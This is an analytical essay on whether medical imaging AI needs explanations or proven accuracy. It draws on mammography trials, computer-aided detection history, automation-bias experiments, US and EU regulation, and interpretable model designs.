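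MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can work well with a program that gives no reasons. Radiologists rejected many of the program's warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk, so the trial did not test the program's accuracy alone. It also had no group that received explanations, so it does not show whether explanations would have helped. The results fit Blackman's review of the arguments for and against requiring explainability, which found a compelling case against autonomous opaque tools, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations.

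### Evidence from ordinary use

MASAI took place at one Swedish reading centre with one make of mammography machine. PRAIM, a German study, covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Vara, which supplied the software, employs some of the authors.

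Vara's program showed radiologists less than Transpara did. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the worklist. If it rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed an alert with the location of the suspicious area, but only after a radiologist had judged the images normal. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

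After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6%. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. In situ cancers made up more than half of the increase in detection, and the increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had not yet followed the women long enough to report interval cancers.

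The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first had no synchronised zoom. Before adjustment, the AI group had *more* recalls than the control group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and its detection rate was only slightly higher, 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues tried several other adjustment methods and got similar results. PRAIM makes it more believable that the Swedish gain in detection can occur elsewhere, but on its own it would be much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

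Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but the study did not directly measure a reduction in workload. In a calculation that left the normal-tagged examinations unread, readings fell by 56.7% and cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. Software working alone would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists using it found in those examinations.

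### The single patient

A track record can be more detailed than a single average, which supporters of explanation say does not tell a physician whether the tool is right about the patient in front of her. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues break down the results for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group by risk score.

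| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, without the extra-high flag | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, with the extra-high flag | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

A radiologist who knows these figures has much more reason to worry about a patient with the extra-high flag than about one with a score of 3, though she has no explanation for either. The table probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it counts only cancers that screening found, and the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked harder when the score was high. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms over low-risk images and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

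Most women with the extra-high flag had no cancer that screening could find, and the score does not distinguish them from those who did. This is tolerable in breast screening because a recalled woman has more imaging, and a biopsy if needed, before anyone treats her for cancer. A wrong flag takes up her time and causes her worry. The view that accuracy is enough is weaker when the program's result can lead to a risky treatment without a second test.

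### When the evidence goes out of date

A trial tests one version of a program on one population with particular equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography program on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the program's threshold.

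Software updates raise the same problem even if the hospital changes nothing. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). This update was an improvement, but a hospital could not have known that without testing it. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

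Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the algorithm on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This is much cheaper than a new trial. It can show how a new version scores old images, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and their response was part of what MASAI tested.

### Few products have this kind of proof

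MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit for AI that flags findings in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. Lunde's search for outcome studies showed that most other image-reading products have no comparable evidence. Even MASAI has not shown that fewer women die with AI-supported screening.

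Supporters can reply that this is a complaint about manufacturers and regulators. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women within 20 months, and only 0.2% of those who came for screening declined to take part, so large trials are possible, at least in screening. The reply is fair, but if proven accuracy justifies using an opaque tool, physicians currently lack that justification for most of the tools on sale.

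### Monitoring in place of explanation

Since no trial can cover every later change, relying on proven accuracy also requires monitoring a tool after a hospital starts using it. Some checks are quick. Transpara's manufacturer had calibrated the program so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% did. A department can notice a difference like this within weeks, before it knows any of the diagnoses. It can also track how many patients it recalls and how many of them turn out to have cancer. During PRAIM, Vara monitored its program's predictions live.

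Missed cancers take much longer to show up. MASAI's interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined the trial in December 2022. A single clinic may also see too few cancers to detect a fault. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and, as in MASAI's AI group, about 79 of them have a cancer that is found at screening or within the following two years. With a sensitivity of 80%, the clinic finds about 63 of these cancers at screening. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 70%, it finds about 55. But the yearly count would typically vary by about eight through chance alone, so the clinic could easily mistake the drop for chance variation. Pooling figures with other clinics would work better, provided that they use the same version of the program on similar equipment.

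The strongest reason not to rely on monitoring alone is that an explanation could in principle reveal a fault as early as the first patient it affects, for example by showing that the program had responded to a label on the film. This would work only if the explanation accurately reflected how the program reached its result and the physician noticed the problem, and a hospital would have to test both before relying on them.

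## The view that assistive tools avoid the problem

Many physicians and manufacturers would say that a hospital need not choose between explanations and proof, because a physician checks the tool's results before anyone acts on them. A junior colleague who says "have another look at the left lung" can be useful even if he cannot say what bothered him. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

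1. The tool only gives advice, and the physician makes the diagnosis.
2. She has the same image in front of her as the tool.
3. She can recognise bad advice and reject it.
4. So she does not need to know how the tool arrived at its advice.

If this view is right, manufacturers can leave their models opaque, and a tool that is sometimes wrong does little harm. But physicians then have to catch the tool's errors, and researchers have tested how well they do so.

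### Whether the tool only advises

Some assistive tools make decisions that no physician reviews. A triage program moves some scans ahead of others, so some patients wait longer. In the MASAI trial, only one radiologist, rather than two, read a mammogram if the software gave it a low risk score.

Advice can also shape a decision that formally belongs to the physician. In a simulation, radiology residents who were shown risk estimates from a language model gave each breast case a BI-RADS category (the standard score for how suspicious a finding is) and then chose a management plan. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when the estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct category, the resident's plan still followed the estimate 19.4% of the time. The opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in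 only 4.3% of evaluations.

The first premise is therefore correct about who signs the report, but a signature does not show how much of the decision was the physician's own.

### Whether she can see what the tool detected

A physician often has information the tool lacks, which may include why the patient came in, the blood test results and last year's scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists different kinds of information and measured how well they did. Contextual information about the patient improved their performance, while AI predictions on average did not. This supports keeping a physician involved, but it is less encouraging about the benefit of adding the tool.

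However, a radiologist who has the same image as the program may not be able to see the finding. Some programs estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next few years from a mammogram that shows no visible cancer. A radiologist cannot tell whether the estimate is right by looking at that mammogram. The second premise works better for visible findings, such as a broken bone.

The physician and the tool are also less independent than they appear, because they read the same image. Suppose both flag the same faint shadow, which is really two blood vessels crossing. Their agreement is then little better than one opinion, but the radiologist may count it as two. Radiologists made this mistake in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, treating their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent.

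### What the physician has to sort out

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 80 have cancer. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 496 | 568 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 9,424 | 9,432 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

About one flag in eight is true. If the physician recalls everyone the tool flags, 496 people have further tests for nothing. To spare some of them she has to reject flags, but if the tool shows only a flag, nothing on the screen separates the 72 true ones from the 496 false ones. She has to separate them by looking at the images. Say she manages to reject half of the false flags and mistakenly rejects a tenth of the true ones. She spares 248 people the extra tests, but about seven people with cancer go home, in addition to the eight the tool missed. (A risk score like the one in MASAI would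 make the sorting easier.)

The eight missed cancers are a harder problem because they are scattered among 9,432 images that the tool did not flag. Requiring an explanation for every flag would therefore not help these patients. They depend on the physician reading the unflagged images as carefully as she would without the tool. That is possible, but hospitals often buy such software to save time, and much of the time it can save is on those images. A department that wants to save time and still catch the cancers the tool misses has to decide how carefully physicians will read them.

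### Twenty years of computer-aided detection

Radiologists in the United States have already tested this arrangement on a large scale in breast screening. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram. CAD gave no reasons for its choices, but radiologists could look at the mammogram themselves and were free to ignore the marks.

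Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread because insurers paid for it. In 2001, radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

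Early results from ordinary practice were poor. Seven of 43 facilities in three states introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Supporters could say that radiologists were still learning to use the software and that many of the images were on film.

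Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at later, fully digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

CAD improved neither sensitivity nor specificity, even when the analysis excluded each radiologist's first year with the software. Among the 107 radiologists who read examinations both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that comparison because it covers only a subgroup. The study was also not randomized, so the sites with and without CAD may have differed in ways the adjustments did not capture.

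One reason for the failure may be the number of marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, which is the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists evidently could reject bad advice, since they rejected nearly all of it, but after dismissing thousands of marks, a radiologist may well dismiss the one that shows a cancer. A large reader study of digital mammograms found that CAD marks had no effect, good or bad, on radiologists' interpretations.

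CAD's silence may have done more harm than its marks. In another reader study, which Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. (This applied to lesions without calcium deposits.)

CAD did better when it replaced a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial of 31,057 women. One reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. American radiologists mostly added CAD to a single reading, so both results can be right.

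Today's deep-learning tools are much more accurate than CAD, which is the best reason not to assume they will fail as it did. At the rates in Lehman's optimistic case, CAD would make 20,000 to 40,000 false marks for every 10,000 women, compared with 496 false flags in the example above. In MASAI, radiologists using a modern program found more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. But regulators approved CAD partly because it did well on test sets, and it took years of ordinary use to show that radiologists were not finding more cancers with it.

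### Whether physicians reject wrong advice

An accurate tool creates a different danger, since physicians learn to believe it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

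| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

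These figures probably overstate the effect in clinical practice. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so if the 12 misleading cases were harder to read, that would explain part of the gap. And a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to similar care. Still, a drop of 60 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain entirely.

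Experience may protect physicians better on other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Some scans had a false AI mark for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, but a specialist who knows the normal variants of these arteries may be able to recognise a false mark.

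When the tool misses something, the physician has no mark to question. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2026, readers assessed 60 screening mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases that the AI had missed and 14 that it had wrongly flagged. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that with the AI, they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

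In the screening example, these rates mean that a radiologist working alone would find between five and six of the eight cancers the tool misses, but only about three when using the tool. She would therefore miss two or three more cancers because the tool didn't flag them. The tool could easily make up for this, since its flags would only have to help her find three cancers among the other 72 that she would have overlooked alone. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of the 72 she would have found without it.

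In the same experiment, readers were right more often with the AI than without it on the mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, a result that automation bias does not predict. Their specificity on these images was 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The images were difficult, and readers working alone raised a false alarm about four times in five. One possible explanation is that working with the AI made readers less inclined to recall women in general, which would lead them to miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms.

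Nina Kottler, the radiologist behind the check on acceptance rates described earlier, told Knowable Magazine that the danger in both directions is "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it". That would explain why telling physicians they can reject a tool's advice does not protect them very well. A radiologist who can overrule a flag she disagrees with still has no way to correct for a change in her own judgement that she hasn't noticed.

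### More findings and more false alarms

AI-REACT, a British study, shows a change in suspicion with a commercial product. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 30 readers to look for bleeding, fractures and other urgent findings on 150 head CT scans. The readers were ten radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and five radiographers, who operate the scanners. All 30 read every scan unaided and then, after at least two weeks, read them all again with a program called qER, which listed the abnormalities it had detected and coloured their locations on the scan.

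With the program, the readers' sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The study's main measure, the area under the curve, did not change significantly. It summarises how well readers separate abnormal scans from normal ones across all thresholds. Novak and colleagues conclude that readers became more willing to call a scan abnormal but no better overall at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. They think readers used the coloured areas as a prompt to look again, but could not dismiss enough of the false ones.

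Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the patients. About two-thirds of the scans in the test set were abnormal. If the same changes held in an emergency department where 10% of scans are abnormal, 1,000 scans would give about seven more true findings and 50 more false alarms. For a possible brain bleed, many physicians would accept that trade-off, particularly if a radiologist reads the scan an hour later.

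The program's weaknesses also limited how much it helped readers. It caught only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers got no better at finding them. The unfavourable results are more credible because Qure.ai, which makes qER, supported the study and employs some of its authors. All readers worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, including the fall in average reading time from 192 to 173 seconds.

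Results for chest X-ray tools are similar. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a prospective study of four commercial products. Some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

Physicians can also give an algorithm's advice too little weight. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did, which is one reason the AI predictions did not help them on average. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it will usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to combine them. This underweighting seems to conflict with Dratsch's results, but a radiologist may ignore a probability that contradicts a firm opinion and still follow a suggested category when she is unsure. In both experiments, radiologists failed to weigh advice according to how good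 it was.

### Reading the image first

One safeguard is to hide the tool's result until the physician has formed her own opinion. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends this for trainees, who would then compare their reasoning with the AI's instead of learning to follow it. She worries that trainees who have AI from the start may never develop the skills to notice its errors, and she argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough "to recognize when the machine is wrong".

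Reading the image before seeing the algorithm's advice preserves a record of what the physician thought, and it removes the risk that the absence of a flag will make her look less carefully. But it does not guarantee that she will stick to a correct opinion. The order made almost no difference in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists who saw wrong, unexplained advice before reading followed it in 36.1% of cases, and those who read first changed their assessment towards it in 33.9%. Reading first also takes longer, because the physician has to do a full reading and then look at the advice.

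Dratsch has suggested other safeguards, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Software could show how probable each output is, and hospitals could teach users about the system's reasoning and make sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Teaching users about the system's reasoning would give supporters of explanation part of what they have been asking for. If physicians need to understand a tool's reasoning to resist its mistakes, then assistive tools do not avoid the problem of explainability, even when a physician makes every diagnosis.

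### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest when the tool points to something the physician can confirm by looking, such as a pneumothorax, and she would have read the whole image anyway. It also helps if flags are rare enough for her to take each one seriously, and if a mistaken flag leads only to another test. Breast screening with a good modern program comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

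This view is much weaker for cancers that the tool leaves unflagged, and for predictions that a person cannot check by looking at the image. The people who gain most from a tool may also be those least able to tell when it is wrong. In AI-REACT, general radiologists did not get significantly better at detecting critically abnormal scans, while emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about what radiologists achieved unaided. A hospital can still use the tool in the emergency department if a radiologist reviews the scans soon afterwards, but then the radiologist is the safeguard, and the emergency clinician's freedom to reject the advice adds less protection.

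### American law

American law accepts a version of the assistive argument, but only if the physician can see the basis for the advice. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

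The FDA issued its current reading of these criteria on 29 January 2026, replacing a version that was three weeks old. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) excludes diagnostic image reading from the exemption. Software that measures a suspected nodule, marks an abnormality or suggests a diagnosis from an image remains a device. This applies to X-rays, scans and photographs of the skin, and to pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A good explanation does not exempt an image-reading tool, because the tool fails the first criterion regardless of whether a physician can review its reasoning.

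For other software, according to the law firm Katten, the FDA asks for a plain-language description of the inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations, along with patient-specific information. Much of this could go in a manual, and it would not necessarily show how the model reached a particular result. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A physician with two minutes to decide may not have time to examine the basis for a result, even if it is on her screen.

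The exclusion of images means more regulation for these tools, but not necessarily more explanation. A manufacturer can still sell an opaque image reader once the FDA has authorised it, usually through the 510(k) procedure. Because the law does not presume that a physician can check an image-reading tool unaided, it requires a review of the product before sale, but it does not give her the explanation expected of exempt software.

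### European law

The European Union's AI Act relies more openly on human oversight. It classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk, and three of its articles are relevant to unexplained diagnoses.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limits. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer could plausibly comply with an opaque model and good documentation.

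Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, but the experiments above give little reason to think that awareness alone is enough.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This mostly doesn't give patients a right to know why a program flagged their scan, because it applies to systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical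 device. Programs for triaging emergency patients are on the list, so some may fall under Article 86.

The AI Act's rules for medical devices are also not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The law firm CMS attributes the wider delay to late standards and guidance and to countries' slowness in setting up national authorities. Until August 2028, EU hospitals will use diagnostic AI under existing medical device rules, without the Act's specific duties on transparency and oversight.

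### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the tool

The assistive argument depends on a physician being free to reject a tool's advice, but she may be less free if a court could hold the rejection against her. Jurors in an American malpractice case typically have to decide whether the physician acted with reasonable care, and by then they know what the patient had.

In one experiment, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants learned that an AI system had detected the abnormality, some that the AI had also missed it, and others that the radiologist had not used AI. In the brain bleed version, slightly more than half sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. That share was only a little lower, about half, when the AI had also missed the bleed, but it was nearly three-quarters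 when the radiologist had overruled an AI that detected it.

Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist in the brain-bleed case if they learned how often the AI's flags were false. This is sensible. In the screening example, seven flags in eight are wrong, so a careful radiologist has to dismiss hundreds and will occasionally dismiss a true one. A juror who hears only about the true flag she dismissed will probably think she ignored a clear warning.

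How the radiologist used the tool also mattered. In a later experiment, about three-quarters of participants thought she had failed in her duty when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with about half when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to ask radiologists to read scans before seeing the AI's result, even if doing so does little to stop them from changing their minds afterward.

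In both experiments, people judged a short written description on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts. But radiologists can see which choice is safer for them without exact percentages. If a radiologist recalls all 568 people the tool flagged, no lawyer can say that she overruled it and missed a cancer, and the 496 who had unnecessary tests are much less likely to sue. By recalling everyone, though, she has stopped doing the checking that was supposed to make an unexplained tool acceptable.

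## The view that models should be interpretable by design

Explanations, trials and checks by a physician are all ways of dealing with a model that nobody can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that hospitals need such models. She argues that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build models whose own steps people can follow.

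### Why an explanation differs from the model

If a second, readable program explained an opaque model and matched it on every possible image, the hospital could discard the model and use that program instead. If the hospital still needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it on some images. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. That explanation is wrong for one result in ten, and a user who cannot tell which ones has little reason to trust the rest.

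Her conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" is stronger than this argument supports. A street map leaves out most of a city without being false, and a partial account of one result could likewise be true. Software can also detect the disagreements she describes by running both programs on the same image, and warn the physician when their results differ.

An explanation that gives the same result as the model for different reasons is harder to catch. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory program could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original program had used race. Similarly, an explanation of a chest X-ray result could name an enlarged heart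 when the model had responded to a pacemaker.

Rudin also prints two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, so neither shows why the model would choose one label over the other.

*No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining interpretable models, says that no rigorous definition of such a model exists and that a widely accepted one is unlikely. Rudin thinks the meaning has to depend on the field. With laboratory values and patient histories, a developer can use a short list of rules or a point score. For images, she starts from how experts explain a visual judgement to each other, by pointing to parts of the image and saying why they matter. Two designs are meant to make a model calculate its result in roughly that way.

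### Naming the findings first

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. First, an ordinary deep-learning network assigns a number to each of several findings a radiologist would recognise. The second stage calculates the result from those numbers alone. The findings are the "concepts", and the short list of them is the "bottleneck" that all the information has to pass through.

Suppose such a model scores a knee X-ray for severe osteoarthritis from three findings. The first stage rates each finding from 0 to 1. The second stage multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts 3, and converts the result into a score with the same formula as in the pneumothorax example. The weights are invented for this example.

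| | Weight | Model's rating | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Bone spur | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Calcification | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed amount | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total (z) | | | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Score | | | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The software flags the knee because its score is above the threshold of 0.5. The radiologist sees that the bone spur rating contributed heavily to the score, checks that part of the X-ray and decides the spur is an image artefact. She changes the rating from 0.8 to 0, which lowers the score to 0.45 and removes the flag. With an opaque model, she could only have accepted or rejected the flag as a whole, and would have had to guess how much the artefact had affected the score.

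Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten findings. Their models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, with a typical error of just over 0.4. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections using values that radiologists had already recorded, and they say that careful studies with people would be needed to show that a radiologist and the model do better together.

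The second stage can be harder to follow than in the table. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used a small neural network with three layers. When they replaced it with a single weighted sum, the predictions were about as accurate, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

The first stage is still opaque, since the model reports a bone spur without showing how it detected one. Grote (2023) gives a conditional defence of interpretable models in *The Allure of Simplicity* and calls such hybrids moderately interpretable. Strongly interpretable models, such as short decision trees, are simple throughout, but he thinks they are unlikely to replace deep learning where it performs very well. The opaque first stage matters less if the radiologist can confirm each finding by looking, as she can with most bone spurs.

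### Comparing the image with stored examples

A prototype network bases its result on how closely parts of an image resemble examples from its training data. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, describe one for breast masses, which they built with Rudin. A radiologist first draws a rectangle around the mass. The model then classifies the mass's edge, or margin, as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with thin spikes, a typical sign of cancer), and uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer:

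1. Layers of filters turn the cropped image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 512 numbers for each cell.
2. The model compares every cell with 11 stored prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. Each prototype is a cell from a training image, so the software can display the piece of mammogram it came from.
3. For each comparison, the model adds up the squared differences between the two sets of 512 numbers. This gives a distance, *d*, which it converts into a similarity: log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a very small constant.
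4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities among the 196 cells.
5. A weighted sum of the 11 averages gives a score for each type of margin, and a weighted sum of those three scores gives the estimate for cancer.

A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 10 gives 0.1. Close matches therefore dominate the result. The radiologist sees which part of the mass matched, the stored example it matched and how similar the two were. The model adds up these similarities to reach its result, so nobody needs a second program to reconstruct them.

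Barnett and colleagues think that a probability of cancer without an explanation would be of little use to a physician. Physicians recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so they would need a good reason not to biopsy a suspicious mass.

The first version of their model, a standard prototype network, was accurate on the validation images but relied on parts with no medically relevant information. The researchers then had a radiologist mark the important parts of the margin on 30 images, and changed the training to penalise matches outside the marked areas. An interpretable design evidently does not stop a model from learning the wrong features, although here the researchers could identify the problem and train against it.

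### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable programs must be less accurate. Those who call a preference for such programs a "lethal prejudice" assume that they are. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

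Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist. Many different models often perform about equally well on a limited set of data, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This argument doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for mammograms or show how to find one. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, and says that developers can build some forms of interpretability into deep learning models without losing accuracy.

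The early experiments with images mostly found small differences. For each row of the table, the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same images.

| Task | Measure | Interpretable design | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading knee arthritis (Koh and colleagues) | Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Identifying 200 bird species (Koh and colleagues) | Wrong answers | 19.9% | 17.5% |
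| Telling malignant from benign breast masses (Barnett and colleagues) | Area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The knee result is the best evidence for Rudin's claim, though an improvement of 0.02 of a grade would hardly matter to a patient. The breast test set had only 78 images, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Radiologists' own estimates scored 0.91. Barnett and colleagues also left out 620 of their 1,136 masses, most of them because other tissue obscured the margin. Radiologists usually order more imaging for such masses, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves the model without a category for more than half of the masses in the collection.

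A hospital would choose between an interpretable model and the best opaque product on sale, which may have been trained on millions of images rather than a few hundred. Grote considers it unclear how IAIA-BL compares with unconstrained deep learning. He notes that some opaque mammography models have reportedly outperformed the average radiologist, though critics have questioned such studies.

He also doubts that small leads on standard test sets mean much, because they sometimes come from quirks of those images. An interpretable model might score lower there but perform better at a new hospital. Koh and colleagues found some evidence for this in an artificial test. They trained models on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place, then changed the places for the test. The opaque model got 63% of the birds wrong, and the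 concept bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. All of them did badly, and the researchers warn that the advantage depends on which concepts a developer chooses and how the test images differ from the training images.

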